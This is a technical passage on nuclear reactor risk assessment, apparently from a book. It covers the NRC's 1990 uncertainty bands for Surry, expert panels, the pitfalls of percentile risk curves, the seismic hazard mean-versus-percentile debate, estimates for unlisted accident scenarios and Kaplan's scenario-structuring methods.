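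The NRC published a worked example that follows run 4 for Surry. In this run the plant loses outside power about once in ten years. In one of the accidents that can follow, the emergency diesel generators fail to start, and a relief valve sticks open and drains the water that the remaining steam-driven pump needs. The core melts through the reactor vessel and, a day or more later, through the concrete floor. The draw for the share of radioactive material that leaves the fuel was 0.828, so the computer took the 82.8th percentile of that distribution, which was 98 percent for iodine. It used the same percentile for all nine groups of radioactive elements, so their releases from the fuel were high or low together. The frequency of all accidents of this type in run 4 was 3.2 × 10⁻⁸ per reactor-year.

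The five sets of runs produced tens of thousands of releases. The team sorted those for Surry into 52 groups of similar releases and calculated the harm from each group in about 2,500 combinations of wind direction and weather. The release in the example would cause no early deaths and an average of 113 later deaths from cancer. It would cause more than 100 cancer deaths in only about one combination in ten, but a few bad combinations pull up the average.

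The risk curve for run n is then

Φₙ(x) = Σ fₙₖ × Pₖ(x), summed over the release groups k,

where fₙₖ is the frequency of release group k in run n, and Pₖ(x) is the chance that the weather turns such a release into more than x deaths. Suppose that there are only two groups, and that the chance of more than 100 deaths is 0.1 for a small release and 0.9 for a large one. A run with frequencies of 10⁻⁶ for the small release and 10⁻⁸ for the large one gives 10⁻⁷ + 0.9 × 10⁻⁸ = 1.09 × 10⁻⁷. A run with frequencies of 2 × 10⁻⁷ and 3 × 10⁻⁷ gives 2.9 × 10⁻⁷. The chances of 0.1 and 0.9 are the same in both runs, because they describe the weather, which is stochastic variability. The frequencies differ because the analysts do not know them.

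The result is a family of 200 risk curves, each with a probability of 1/200. This method keeps each curve whole, whereas Kaplan and Garrick's convolution gave a separate distribution at each level of harm. The NRC thought a plot of all 200 would be cluttered, so it drew four lines instead. At 100 deaths, for example, the analysts sorted the 200 frequencies, took the tenth lowest as the 5th percentile, found the median and the 95th percentile in the same way, and averaged all 200 for the mean. They repeated this at many other numbers of deaths and joined the points, so the four lines need not match the curve from any single run.

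### Distributions from expert panels

Some of the most important inputs had no widely accepted data. A second volume of the NRC's *Severe Accident Risks* describes how seven panels, each with three to ten experts, supplied distributions for these inputs. The experts came from the nuclear industry, universities, and the NRC and its contractors. Specialists in decision analysis warned them that people tend to be overconfident and had them practice on almanac questions with known answers. The experts heard presentations on each issue, spent one to four months on their own analyses, and met again to discuss their methods. They did not discuss their estimates, because people in groups tend to conform. Interviewers then questioned each expert in private, and the study team averaged the distributions with equal weights.

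One panel of three experts estimated the probabilities of leaks of different sizes from the shaft seals of the main reactor pumps if the seals lost cooling. The Zion study and Sandia's review of it had assumed that uncooled seals would always leak badly. The 1990 study included the experts' uncertainty in its bands.

Another panel considered how much radioactive material would leave the fuel. One expert extrapolated from laboratory experiments, and another relied on many computer simulations. A third thought that better experiments would not help much, because nobody knew the temperatures inside a collapsing core. The fourth found the data on tellurium so contradictory that they judged any release fraction between zero and one equally likely. The estimates often varied more between experts than between radioactive elements.

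The panels came closer than most groups do to Kaplan and Garrick's condition of identical evidence, because the experts had the same briefings and reading lists and heard one another's reasoning. If months of shared preparation cannot remove the differences between their assessments, the principle that identical evidence leads to identical assessments gives little practical help with a question like this one.

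The choice of an ordinary average also mattered. If three experts put the chance of a steam explosion that breaks the containment at 1 in 10,000 and a fourth thinks it certain, the ordinary average is about 0.25. The geometric mean, which Rasmussen's team had used for the control rods, is 0.001. An ordinary average gives a lone pessimist's view full weight, which seems right if the analysts have no reason to trust that expert less than the others, but one person's opinion can then account for nearly all of the result.

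### The results for Surry

At Surry, the median frequency of accidents causing more than 1,000 later cancer deaths was 5 × 10⁻⁷ per reactor-year, or one in 2 million. The mean was about 10⁻⁶, and the 95th percentile was 4 × 10⁻⁶. For more than 10,000 deaths, the median was 5 × 10⁻⁹, a hundred times lower, and the mean was between 10⁻⁸ and 10⁻⁷.

*Perspectives and Uses*, the third part of the NRC's report, inverts the same curves to give the number of deaths at a fixed frequency. These are the figures for accidents at Surry that begin inside the plant, excluding fires.

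| Frequency per reactor-year | Early deaths, median curve | Early deaths, mean curve | Later cancer deaths, median curve | Later cancer deaths, mean curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1 million | 0 | 0 | 400 | 1,000 |
| 1 in 10 million | 0 | 3 | 4,000 | 8,000 |
| 1 in 100 million | 0 | 40 | 9,000 | 20,000 |
| 1 in 1 billion | 8 | 100 | 20,000 | 40,000 |

At a frequency of 1 in 100 million, some of the curves show a risk of early deaths and others show none. In WASH-1400, the curve for the same type of reactor reached 1,000 early deaths at that frequency.

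Better models and changes to the plant contributed to the fall in the estimates. The new analysts estimated that small leaks of cooling water were ten times as frequent as Rasmussen's team had thought, because they counted failures of the pump seals. But Surry had since connected the emergency systems of its two reactors so that one could supply the other. The estimated frequency of core damage from leaks therefore still fell.

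### Why the mean is so high in the band

The mean curve for early deaths at Surry rises above the 95th percentile curve at about 150 deaths. Beyond that point, fewer than ten of the 200 runs determine the mean.

Suppose that 8 runs give a frequency of 10⁻⁷ and the other 192 give 10⁻¹⁰. The 95th percentile is the 190th value in ascending order, which is 10⁻¹⁰. The mean is about 4 × 10⁻⁹, 40 times higher. The 8 high runs supply almost all of the mean, as one unlikely possibility did for the invented facility with three accident scenarios.

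The wider a log-normal distribution is, the higher the percentile at which its mean falls. If the 95th percentile is 10 times the median, the mean is at about the 76th percentile. If the 95th percentile is more than about 220 times the median, the mean is above the 95th percentile. At 1,000 later cancer deaths, the 95th percentile for Surry was 8 times the median. A log-normal distribution of that width has a mean 2.2 times its median, close to the factor of 2 that the NRC found. Early deaths have a much wider distribution because they require a release above a threshold, which most runs produce only rarely.

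The average number of later cancer deaths per reactor-year also varied between runs by a factor of nearly 1,000, from 0.000078 to 0.075. The run with the highest average accounted for about 7 percent of the overall mean.

When a mean depends on a handful of runs, another set of 200 could have given a noticeably different one. The NRC sensibly suggested examining each extreme run as a complete risk analysis, to learn which assumptions made its results so bad.

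Such skewed distributions also make it hard to say which accidents contribute most to risk. Suppose one run gives a total risk of 1, with 90 percent of it from power failures, and another gives 100, with 10 percent from power failures. The two shares average 50 percent, but power failures account for only 10.9 of the combined 101, or about 11 percent of the mean risk. The NRC charted shares of the mean risk and acknowledged that analysts had not agreed on which calculation was better.

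### What the bands leave out

Every run used the same model of what happens after a release. The team varied the weather but not the assumptions about how the plume spreads, how fast people leave, or how many cancers a given dose causes. In the main calculation, 99.5 percent of the people within ten miles evacuated. The NRC said that its schedule had not allowed an uncertainty analysis of this stage and that it planned to do one later.

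The table for Surry allows a rough estimate of how much this matters. If radiation causes 2.5 times as many cancer deaths as the model assumed, an accident modelled as causing 400 deaths would cause 1,000, and the median frequency of more than 1,000 deaths would double from 5 × 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶. An accident modelled as causing 4,000 deaths would cause 10,000, and the median frequency of more than 10,000 deaths would rise by a factor of 20, from 5 × 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁷. The increase is much larger at the right-hand end because the curve is steeper there. The NRC described the 5th and 95th percentile curves as "a reasonable display of the bounds", which seems too generous for the largest accidents.

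The team analyzed fires and earthquakes only at Surry and Peach Bottom. At Peach Bottom, the mean curve for fires reached 8,000 later cancer deaths at a frequency of one in a million, compared with 1,000 for other accidents inside the plant. The bands for Sequoyah, Grand Gulf and Zion therefore omit fires, which dominated at one of the two plants where the team analyzed them. For earthquakes, the team had two sets of estimates of how often strong shaking occurs, one from Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory and one from the Electric Power Research Institute. It reported separate results for each and left readers to choose between them.

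The analysts also sampled only the uncertainties they expected to matter most, partly because computer capacity was limited. They included uncertainties about both models and data, but did not consistently try to separate the effects of the two.

### How the NRC told readers to interpret the bands

The NRC warned readers to treat core damage frequencies below 10⁻⁵ per reactor-year, and risks at or below 10⁻⁷, with caution, because events that nobody had studied could matter more than those in the models. Three of the four rows in the table for Surry are at or below 10⁻⁷, and the median frequency of 10,000 cancer deaths is one-twentieth of that. The agency still plotted the curves far below 10⁻⁷, which was useful for comparing plants but made the curves look better supported than they were.

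Grand Gulf's median core damage frequency was about 10⁻⁶ per reactor-year, but its 95th percentile was above 10⁻⁵. The NRC thought that reporting only the median would be incomplete.

The agency also advised comparing plants by how far their distributions overlap, not by their means alone. Readers could be fairly confident that core damage was less frequent at Grand Gulf than at Surry or Sequoyah, but the difference between Surry and Sequoyah was not very significant. For checking a plant against a limit, the agency advised looking at how much of the plant's distribution lies below that limit. If the median equals the limit, the probability that the plant meets it is 50 percent.

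The NRC explained in an appendix that the final distributions were subjective because many of the inputs came from experts. They were expressions of "belief rather than of knowledge", and the true value might fall outside the experts' whole range. This was a clearer warning than the public had received with WASH-1400. In defending its use of expert panels, the agency claimed only that the combined opinion of experts should be better than the opinion of non-experts.

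### The reviews of the two drafts

The NRC published a first draft in February 1987, and three groups reviewed it. Herbert Kouts led a panel on its method of estimating uncertainty, William Kastenberg led one on the draft as a whole, and Leo LeSage chaired a committee of the American Nuclear Society. Much of the criticism concerned the use of expert judgment, and for the second draft the team adopted the formal panels, with their private interviews and written reasoning. The analysts also revised their treatment of molten fuel that sprays out of a failing reactor vessel and heats the containment. The NRC said that both the analyses and the report changed substantially.

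The second draft came out in June 1989, and the Commission appointed a new committee under Kouts to review it. Its members included Rasmussen, Apostolakis, Kastenberg and LeSage. Taylor (1990), in *Final Reports of the NUREG-1150 Review Committees*, told the commissioners that this committee and the American Nuclear Society's both wanted the NRC to publish a final version as soon as possible. Neither asked for a major new analysis.

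Kouts's committee nevertheless devoted sections of its report to several problems that the bands raised, including how to display wide and lopsided distributions, whether to use means or medians, and whether analysts should ignore very rare accidents. It also discussed the influence of a plant's management, and harmful actions by operators, which Commissioner Asselstine had asked about in 1984.

James Taylor, the NRC's executive director for operations, listed three main revisions for the final version. The staff would rewrite the chapters that interpreted the results, add technical detail on some important issues, and account for changes that Commonwealth Edison had promised to make at Zion. The promised changes concerned the cooling water systems behind the accident that was missing from the original Zion study. The final report shows the original estimate for Zion and marks the recalculated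 mean separately, so readers can see how much these changes would help.

### Later NRC studies

The NRC's State-of-the-Art Reactor Consequence Analyses (SOARCA), published in 2012, re-examined Surry and Peach Bottom with more detailed models. It covered only a few accident scenarios and modeled each one with and without the portable equipment and emergency procedures that the NRC had required after the attacks of September 11, 2001. In most scenarios, successful use of these measures prevented any release outside the plant. Without them, the releases were generally smaller and slower than in the NRC's older studies, and the risk of early death was close to zero.

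The NRC later analyzed the uncertainty it had left out in 1990. In 2013 it completed an analysis of a long power failure at Peach Bottom that varied the inputs for both the accident inside the plant and the harm outside it. A similar study of Surry followed. These analyses are narrower in scope than the 1990 curves but give more information about the consequences of a power failure. They show how much the harm could vary if a particular accident happened. Because they do not combine all accidents into one family of risk curves, a reader cannot use them to find how often a plant would cause 1,000 deaths.

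The more recent Level 3 PRA Project returns to that larger question for a whole site, covering two reactors and the spent fuel in their pools and dry storage casks. The 1990 study treated one reactor at a time. A single cause, such as an earthquake or the loss of outside power, can make both reactors on a site fail, so adding their separate curves would give the wrong frequency for the largest releases.

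## Why percentile curves mislead

The percentile lines the NRC drew for each plant are correct for reading the frequency at a single size of harm. But a percentile line looks like a risk curve, and a reader who treats it as one can make four mistakes.

### A plant that cannot exist

Suppose a plant is in one of two states, and the analyst thinks they are equally likely. In state A, fatal accidents are fairly common but nearly always kill only one person. In state B, they are a hundred times rarer, but each one kills 100 people.

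| | Any death, per year | 100 deaths, per year | Expected deaths per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| State A | 0.01 | 0.000001 | 0.0101 |
| State B | 0.0001 | 0.0001 | 0.0100 |
| 90th percentile curve | 0.01 | 0.0001 | 0.0199 |
| 10th percentile curve | 0.0001 | 0.000001 | 0.0002 |
| Mean curve | 0.00505 | 0.0000505 | 0.01005 |

The 90th percentile curve follows state A's curve at its left end and state B's at its right end. It describes an impossible plant, with the frequent accidents of state A and the large accidents of state B. The 10th percentile curve combines the lower-risk end of each state's curve and is just as impossible.

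An emergency planner might want to know what share of fatal accidents kill 100 people. The 90th percentile curve gives 1 in 100, but the share is 1 in 10,000 in state A, and in state B every fatal accident kills 100 people.

The mean curve matches neither state. Its ratio is also 1 in 100, but this ratio is meaningful because it is the probability that a fatal accident next year, if one happens, kills 100 people. If the analyst lowered the probability of state B to 0.2, this figure would fall to about 1 in 390, while the 90th percentile curve would not change.

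### Less confidence in the whole curve than in any point

At each size of harm, the true frequency has a 95 percent probability of being at or below the 95th percentile curve. The probability that the whole true curve is at or below it is usually lower.

Suppose the frequency of one-death accidents depends on maintenance, the frequency of 100-death accidents depends on the strength of the containment, and the uncertainties about the two are independent. The probability that the true curve is below the 95th-percentile curve at both points is then 0.95 × 0.95, or about 90 percent. For ten sizes of harm with independent uncertainties, the probability would be about 60 percent.

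The points on a real curve are rarely so independent, because the frequency of 10 or more deaths includes the frequency of 100 or more. If a single unknown moves the whole curve up or down, the probability that the curve stays below the line at every point is still 95 percent. The percentile curves alone do not show which case applies. An analyst who has kept the whole curves, as the NRC's team did, can count how many stay below the line at every point.

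### The expected harm of a percentile curve

If every fatal accident kills either one person or 100, the expected number of deaths a year is

Φ(1) + 99 × Φ(100),

which counts one death for every fatal accident and 99 more for each large one. States A and B give almost exactly the same answer, about 0.01. The 90th percentile curve gives 0.0199, twice what is possible in either state, and the 10th percentile curve gives 0.0002. A reader would conclude that the expected harm is uncertain by a factor of 100, when the analyst knows it to within 1 percent.

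The mean curve does not have this problem. Its expected harm, 0.01005, is the average of the two states' expected harms. This holds because the average of a sum equals the sum of the averages, which is not generally true of percentiles.

The error can also make a plant look too safe. Suppose a plant probably has 0.002 expected deaths a year, but there is a 6 percent chance that small accidents are far more frequent and a separate 6 percent chance that large ones are. Either would raise the expected deaths to about 0.1 a year. At each end of the plot, the much higher frequency has a probability of only 6 percent, so the 90th percentile curve misses it and gives about 0.003 deaths a year. But there is a 12 percent chance that the expected deaths are about 0.1 a year, so their true 90th percentile is about 0.1.

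Earthquake engineers face the same problem when they estimate how often a building will fail. They combine a hazard curve, which shows how often shaking reaches or exceeds each strength, with the building's chance of failing at each strength. A median hazard curve leaves out the chance that the hazard is much worse than the middle estimate, so the analyst has to account for that uncertainty elsewhere. Hadjian's *Extension of Seismic Zonation Maps for Design at Any Preselected Failure Probability* uses the median curve and accounts for the uncertainty by widening the distribution that describes the building's chance of failure.

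In Hadjian's formula, a spread of ζ in the hazard, measured on a logarithmic scale, multiplies the failure frequency by exp(K²ζ²/2), where K is the steepness of the hazard curve and is typically about 3. Hadjian (2004), in *Earthquake Reliability of Structures*, found a ζ of about 0.3 in one set of hazard curves, which gives a factor of 1.5 when K is 3. If ζ were 0.6, an engineer who used the median curve and ignored the spread would underestimate the failure frequency by a factor of 5.

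### Two designs that share an unknown

Kaplan and Garrick advised comparing two designs by viewing their families of risk curves side by side. This fails when design B always has half the frequency of design A, because the plots do not show that the two frequencies are linked. Suppose that A's frequency of a 100-death accident is somewhere between 0.00001 and 0.001 a year, and that an extra valve gives B half that frequency. B's range is then 0.000005 to 0.0005 a year, which overlaps most of A's even though B is always safer.

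B is certainly safer, but on a logarithmic plot the two bands overlap over 85 percent of their height. A reader who treated them as independent unknowns, with all values in each band equally likely on the logarithmic scale, would conclude that B is safer with a probability of only about 64 percent.

Plotting every whole curve would not help, unless the analyst also marked which curve for A goes with which curve for B.

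Comparing the plots side by side works better when the unknowns are unrelated, as they mostly would be for a reactor and a dam, or when the gap between the designs is much larger than the shared uncertainty. In 1990 the NRC advised comparing plants by how much their distributions overlap, but this method has the same limitation whenever the plants share an uncertain input.

### The mean and the percentiles in seismic hazard

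Earthquake specialists argued most openly about which curve to use. They build a family of hazard curves with a logic tree, in which each fork is a choice between models, such as two formulas for how shaking weakens with distance. Each branch has a weight, and each path through the tree produces one curve.

In 2005, Norman Abrahamson and Julian Bommer argued for describing the hazard in probabilistic seismic hazard analysis (PSHA) by percentiles, and Robin McGuire and colleagues replied that the mean hazard is the hazard. *Accounting for Epistemic Uncertainty in PSHA*, by Marzocchi, Taroni and Selva, calls the two views irreconcilable. In *Philosophical aspects of probabilistic seismic hazard analysis (PSHA)*, Zanetti, Chiffi and Petrini (2023) count Bommer among the later defenders of percentiles, such as the 85th or 90th, and Roger Musson among the defenders of the mean.

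The National Academies' *Treatment of Uncertainty*, a 1997 review of proposed guidelines for seismic studies, had already made a strong case for the mean. One analyst may treat earthquakes as equally likely anywhere in a zone, which makes their location a matter of chance, while another may model individual faults whose positions nobody knows, which makes it a matter of ignorance. Both get about the same mean hazard, but their percentile curves, including the medians, differ greatly. The uninspected weld likewise had the same mean break frequency under either reading of the imagined experiment, but the 95th percentile was 0.01 a year under one and 0.00109 under the other. A decision based on percentiles therefore depends partly on an arbitrary choice of model.

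Marzocchi and colleagues defended the full distribution with an example about coins. Tim has two coins, which come up heads with frequencies of 0.3 and 0.4, and Tom has three, with frequencies of 0.7, 0.7 and 0.8. If, before every toss, someone picks one of the boys at random and then one of his coins at random, the long-run frequency of heads is 0.54. If the same unknown boy tosses the same unknown coin every time, the long-run frequency is 0.3, 0.4, 0.7 or 0.8, but never 0.54. They thought a hazard analysis is like the second case, since the ground under a site does not change from one year to the next.

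This matters when someone checks a forecast against the record. After 100 tosses of one coin, a tester who compared the result with 54 heads would usually reject the analysis, even though the analyst's list included the right coin. But Marzocchi and colleagues also wrote that the mean represents the distribution no better than the median or the mode. That goes too far, because the probability of heads on the next toss is 0.54 in both cases, and only the mean gives it. The two sides were partly answering different questions, since McGuire's side wanted the probability of strong shaking and the other wanted the range in which the true frequency might lie.

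Some critics also objected that the branch weights cannot be probabilities, because no model of an earthquake zone is exactly true. Musson (2012), in *On the nature of logic trees in probabilistic seismic hazard assessment*, replied that this matters only if one takes the branches to represent true models. Musson instead interprets a weight as the probability that a model is the one analysts should use.

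The 1997 panel thought the mean was not always enough. It cited Daniele Veneziano's result that decisions should depend only on the mean if the mean will not change during the life of the project. If new research may change the mean, the owner should also consider by how much, because an increase could force expensive strengthening of a finished building, while a decrease would save little. Percentile curves do not measure this possible change, because they include ignorance that nobody will resolve in time. The panel suggested plotting one mean curve for each expert instead, but admitted that this uses the present experts' disagreement as a proxy for what science may later discover.

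In *The Use and Misuse of Logic Trees in Probabilistic Seismic Hazard Analysis*, Bommer and Frank Scherbaum also asked whether it is more rational to average the shaking at a given frequency than to average the frequencies at each level of shaking, since engineers usually design for the shaking that has some fixed frequency. The two averages differ. Suppose that two curves are equally likely, and that shaking with a frequency of 1 in 10,000 a year is 0.2 g on one and 0.4 g on the other (g is the acceleration of gravity). On both curves, the frequency falls tenfold when the shaking doubles. The average shaking is 0.30 g, but the mean hazard curve reaches 1 in 10,000 at about 0.33 g. A building designed for 0.30 g would face shaking stronger than that about 1.4 times as often as its designers intended.

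The dispute was mainly about which line engineers should use, and less about whether a percentile line is a curve. OpenQuake's *Logic-trees*, the manual for a widely used hazard program, still describes computing percentiles separately at each level of shaking and reports that the debate has continued since 2005.

### The island of Transmithaca

Epidemiologists had the same difficulty during the COVID-19 pandemic, when they simulated hundreds of possible epidemics and published percentiles for each day. *Fixed-time descriptive statistics underestimate extremes of epidemic curve ensembles* (Juul, Græsbøll and colleagues, 2020) illustrates the problem with an imaginary island, Transmithaca, where everything about a virus is known except when it will arrive. The island's epidemiologists simulate many arrival dates and publish the daily percentiles. The islanders therefore prepare for a peak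 of 2,000 to 3,000 infections, although every simulation peaks above 4,000. On any given day, most of the simulated epidemics have not yet peaked or are already over, so the daily percentiles stay far below the peaks.

Juul and colleagues found the same effect in 500 epidemics they had helped simulate for Denmark, assuming that Danes would stop social distancing. In 67 percent of them, the peak in daily hospital admissions was above the 75th percentile for the day it occurred. In two scenarios with better distancing, the figures were 54 and 38 percent. Risk curves only fall from left to right, so they have no peaks that percentile curves could leave out. But they can cross one another as epidemic curves can, and the curves for states A and B do.

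### Other ways to draw the family

The simplest alternative is to plot a random sample of whole curves. Each line then represents a possible state of the world, and the reader can see where the curves cross. But the plot is harder to read and does not show the 95th percentile. A small sample also often misses rare states. If a state has a probability of 1 percent, about 60 percent of samples of 50 curves will not include it. Yet a few rare curves may supply most of the mean, as at Surry.

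An analyst can instead rank the curves by expected harm and plot the ones at the 5th, 50th and 95th percentiles. Each plotted line is then a real member of the family, and its label is correct for expected harm. Kaplan and Garrick's "figures of demerit" provide the ranking, but the reader has to accept the analyst's measure of harm. State A is slightly worse than state B if the measure is the number of deaths, but B is about 50 times worse than A if the measure is the square of that number. A curve ranked below the 95th percentile can also be far above the plotted line at some sizes of harm.

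Bands drawn to contain entire curves correct the overconfidence about the whole curve. If the frequencies at two sizes of harm are independent, the upper line has to be at the 97.5th percentile at each size for the whole curve to stay below it with 95 percent probability. With ten sizes, it has to be at about the 99.5th. In a family of 200 runs, the 97.5th percentile depends on the five highest runs and the 99.5th on the single highest, so the wider band is also less reliable.

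Juul and colleagues built such bands by ranking the curves. In one version, they drew 50 curves at random, shaded the area between the highest and lowest of them at each point, and gave a mark to every curve in the family that lay entirely inside. After 100 draws, they treated the curves with the most marks as the most central and used the area spanned by the most central 90 percent as the band. The result depends on the ranking method, and Juul and colleagues called for a thorough study of the trade-offs. The edge of such a band can still be a curve that no possible state would produce. For example, the upper edge of a band that covers the curves for A and B is the curve of the impossible plant.

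The functional boxplot is the best-known display of this type. According to *Sparse Functional Boxplots for Multivariate Curves* (2021), Sun and Genton proposed it in 2011. It usually ranks each curve by its band depth, the share of all pairs of curves that completely enclose it. The plot shows the most central curve, shades the area spanned by the central half of the curves, and marks outliers separately. A curve can be an outlier because of its shape alone (*Statdepth*, 2023), so the method can find a curve that crosses the others without reaching any extreme value.

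Popelin and Iooss (2014), in *Visualization tools for uncertainty and sensitivity analyses on thermal-hydraulic transients*, applied the functional boxplot to 100 simulations of the temperature of the metal tubes around a reactor's fuel after a large pipe break. The number of outliers depended strongly on a tuning factor, set to 1.5 by default as in ordinary boxplots. In a risk assessment, the word "outlier" could lead readers to ignore the extreme curves, which may account for most of the expected harm.

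Band depth also produces ties, as *Functional Outlier Detection and Taxonomy by Sequential Transformations* (2018) notes. The four risk curves of the invented facility with three accident scenarios make six pairs. The lowest and highest curves each lie within three pairs (a curve counts as lying within any pair it belongs to), and the two middle curves each lie within four. The middle curves tie even though one has a probability of 0.45 and the other 0.05, because band depth ignores the curves' probabilities. Popelin and Iooss break such a tie by averaging the two curves, and the average again matches no possible state.

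When the reader has one specific question, the analyst can answer it by counting curves. Juul and colleagues plotted the share of their simulations in which hospitals would receive at least a given number of new patients every day for at least a given number of days. In a risk assessment, the same kind of count gives the probability that the risk curve crosses an acceptance line. The answer is exact for the family of curves, but the analyst has to know the question in advance, and the count doesn't answer other questions.

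None of these displays shows that design B is safer than design A. To compare them, the analyst has to run both designs with the same draw of every shared unknown, divide B's frequency by A's in each run, and plot the ratios. For the two reactor designs, the ratio is one half in every run. If the designs were less alike, the plot would show how often B is worse and at which sizes of harm. Using the same draws requires one team to have both models, or two teams to agree on their draws in advance. The owner also needs the absolute frequencies to decide whether the extra valve is worth its price, because the valve could prevent anywhere from one accident in 2,000 years to one in 200,000 years.

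## Finding the scenarios, and allowing for those missed

A family of risk curves covers only the scenarios on the analyst's list, so an accident that nobody listed does not raise any curve. In 1981 Kaplan and Garrick paraphrased critics of the Reactor Safety Study as objecting that the possible scenarios are infinite and any list is finite, so they would never trust the results, however careful the work.

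Kaplan and Garrick agreed that every list of scenarios is incomplete, but they did not agree that the country should therefore stop building reactors. Any alternative would also need a risk analysis, which would have gaps too, so they concluded that incompleteness could not count against one option alone. They were right that every analysis has gaps, but the gaps may be much larger for one option than for another.

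### Estimating the frequency of the unlisted

Kaplan and Garrick added an "other" category to the list for every scenario not listed elsewhere. They conceded that this looked like a logical trick, but thought it "a little bit more than a trick" because it turned an emotional question about what analysts had missed into a question about a number. They proposed estimating that number with Bayes' theorem, as for turbine trips. The evidence is that no scenario in the "other" category has ever happened at any plant, because analysts would have listed any that had.

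They did not work an example, but it is easy to supply one. If unlisted accidents have a frequency φ, the probability of seeing none in T reactor-years is e^(−φT). The analyst multiplies this by a prior. The statistician Harold Jeffreys proposed a standard prior for people who know almost nothing about a frequency, with a density proportional to 1/√φ. After k events in T years, it gives a mean frequency of

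(k + ½) ÷ T.

With no event in 5,000 reactor-years, the mean frequency is 0.5 ÷ 5,000 = 0.0001 a year. This estimate is very uncertain, with a 95th percentile about 1,000 times the 5th.

A frequency of 0.0001 is twice the Reactor Safety Study's estimate for all core melts together, and about 100 times the NRC's median core damage frequency for Grand Gulf in 1990. Adding it to the Grand Gulf results would obscure the NRC's findings about the plant. Bringing the mean down to one in a million would take 500,000 reactor-years without a surprise, or 1,250 years for 400 reactors.

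The same formula shows why the gaps differ between options. A type of power station with 100,000 years of operation and no surprises would get an allowance of 0.000005 a year, one-twentieth of the reactor's.

The answer depends mostly on the analyst's prior. If the analyst treats all frequencies as equally likely at the start, the mean doubles to 0.0002. Another analyst might think the frequency is one in a million with probability 0.9 and one in 10,000 with probability 0.1. After 5,000 clean reactor-years, that analyst's mean is about 0.000007, not much below the 0.000011 they started with. The two results differ by a factor of nearly 30.

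The "other" category also needs a consequence before the analyst can place it on a risk curve. Kaplan and Garrick did not explain how to choose one. In the invented facility with three accident scenarios, 100-death accidents had a mean frequency of about 0.00005 a year after 1,000 accident-free facility-years. With Jeffreys' prior, unlisted accidents have a mean frequency of 0.0005 a year. If one in ten of them would kill 100 people, the frequency of accidents killing 100 or more doubles. If all of them would, it rises elevenfold.

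### A count that is always zero

A more basic problem is that the count of events in the "other" category must always be zero. Kaplan and Garrick noted this but treated the zero as "a perfectly good piece of evidence like any other."

Suppose 1,000 unlisted scenarios each have a frequency of one in a million per reactor-year, for a combined frequency of 0.001. About five of them will happen in 5,000 reactor-years, and the analysts will add each one to the list after it happens. The other 995 scenarios will still have a combined frequency of 0.000995 per reactor-year, but the "other" category will have a count of zero. Jeffreys' prior then gives an estimate of 0.0001, about a tenth of the true value, and would give the same estimate if there had been 50 surprises.

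It is better to count the surprises as they happen. Five in 5,000 reactor-years is a rate of 0.001 per reactor-year, which is almost exactly right. Alan Turing and I. J. Good worked out a general form of this estimate. For a naturalist catching butterflies, the chance that the next one belongs to a new species is roughly the share of the catch made up of species caught only once.

For reactors, the analyst has to decide what counts as a surprise. The Reactor Safety Study had listed small losses of coolant, which is how the accident at Three Mile Island began, but risk models left out mistakes like those the operators made. The 1,500 reactor-years up to early 1983 give a frequency of unlisted accidents of about 0.0003 per reactor-year if that accident is not counted as a surprise, and 0.001 if it is. An estimate based on past surprises may also be too high for the present, because engineers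 usually fix the weakness an accident reveals and look for similar ones.

Reviewers can find missed scenarios before an accident happens, as Sandia's reviewers did when they found that the Zion study had omitted a loss of cooling water. An analyst could record how much core melt frequency each review adds and use that to set the allowance for missed scenarios in the next study. The allowance in the Indian Point study was too small to cover even one pipe break that the study had omitted.

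### Departures from the plan

In the 1990s Kaplan worked on making the "other" category smaller. He collected the methods for finding scenarios under the name "theory of scenario structuring". He described finding scenarios as "part science and a large part art", and he intended the theory to make it more scientific.

He advised analysts to begin by clearly describing the as-planned scenario, S₀, in which everything goes right. He pictured it as a path through the system's possible states. For a reactor, a state might consist of the power level, the pressure and temperature of the water, and the position of each valve. Every risk scenario leaves the planned path at an initiating event and continues to an end state. The analyst can therefore move along the planned path and ask at each point what could push the system off it.

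Kaplan described event trees as an outgoing search, because they run forward from an initiating event, and fault trees as an incoming search, because they run back from a harmful end state. An outgoing search cannot reveal an initiating event that the analyst never thought to start from, though an incoming one might. An incoming search will not reveal a kind of harm that nobody chose as an end state.

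The analyst can also start in the middle of a scenario and draw trees in both directions. The plant damage states in the Zion and Indian Point studies were such middle states, since the plant model described how they could arise and the containment model described what could follow.

There are infinitely many paths, so each category on a list, such as "pipe break", has to stand for many of them. A partition is a set of categories that do not overlap and leave no gaps. Kaplan included S₀ in the set, so if every trial follows exactly one path, the probabilities of all the categories add up to one.

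Suppose breaks more than 2 inches wide have a frequency of 0.0005 per reactor-year, and those more than 6 inches wide have a frequency of 0.0001. An analyst who divides the range at 2 and 6 inches gets small, medium and large breaks, with no overlap or gap between them. The frequency of medium breaks is 0.0005 − 0.0001 = 0.0004 per reactor-year.

The analyst studies a 3-inch break as typical of the medium category and finds that either of two emergency pumps can keep the core covered. Each pump fails one time in 100, independently of the other, so both fail one time in 10,000. The analyst therefore estimates that medium breaks melt the core with a frequency of 0.0004 × 0.0001 = 4 × 10⁻⁸. But suppose that breaks over 4 inches require both pumps. Breaks between 4 and 6 inches have a frequency of 0.0001, and at least one pump fails about one time in 50, so these breaks alone melt the core with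 a frequency of 2 × 10⁻⁶. The true figure for the medium category is about 50 times the analyst's, even though the partition covered every accident.

### Asking how to cause a failure

Kaplan thought the Russian theory of inventive problem solving (TRIZ, from its Russian initials) could help with the part of finding scenarios that was art. One branch of TRIZ is anticipatory failure determination. Kaplan explained that risk analysts ask what can go wrong, while users of this method ask, "If I wanted to make something go wrong, how could I do it?" This makes the search for scenarios a problem of invention, so analysts can use TRIZ's techniques for inventors. *The Anticipatory Failure Determination Fact Sheet* (1999) traces the method to earlier Russian work called "subversion analysis".

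In 1999 Kaplan published a short book on the method with three TRIZ specialists, Svetlana Visnepolschi, Boris Zlotin and Alla Zusman. Domb (2000) explains in *Book Review* that the method has two versions. For a failure that has already happened, the analyst looks for a way to make it happen every time, then tests the explanation by experiment. For failures that have not happened yet, the analyst invents them and looks for ways to prevent them.

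The change of question is useful because someone who asks what could go wrong with two emergency generators is likely to consider each in turn and multiply their probabilities of failure. Asked how to stop both, the same person will look for a single act that would do it, such as filling both tanks from the same delivery of contaminated fuel. This common-cause failure could also happen by accident.

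There is little evidence on how much the method adds to established ones. In failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), analysts consider how each part of a system could fail. In a hazard and operability study (HAZOP), they consider what would happen if each planned flow or temperature were too high or too low. Domb's review praised the book's case studies but did not compare how many failures different methods find. Domb also edited the *TRIZ Journal*, and so was not a neutral judge.

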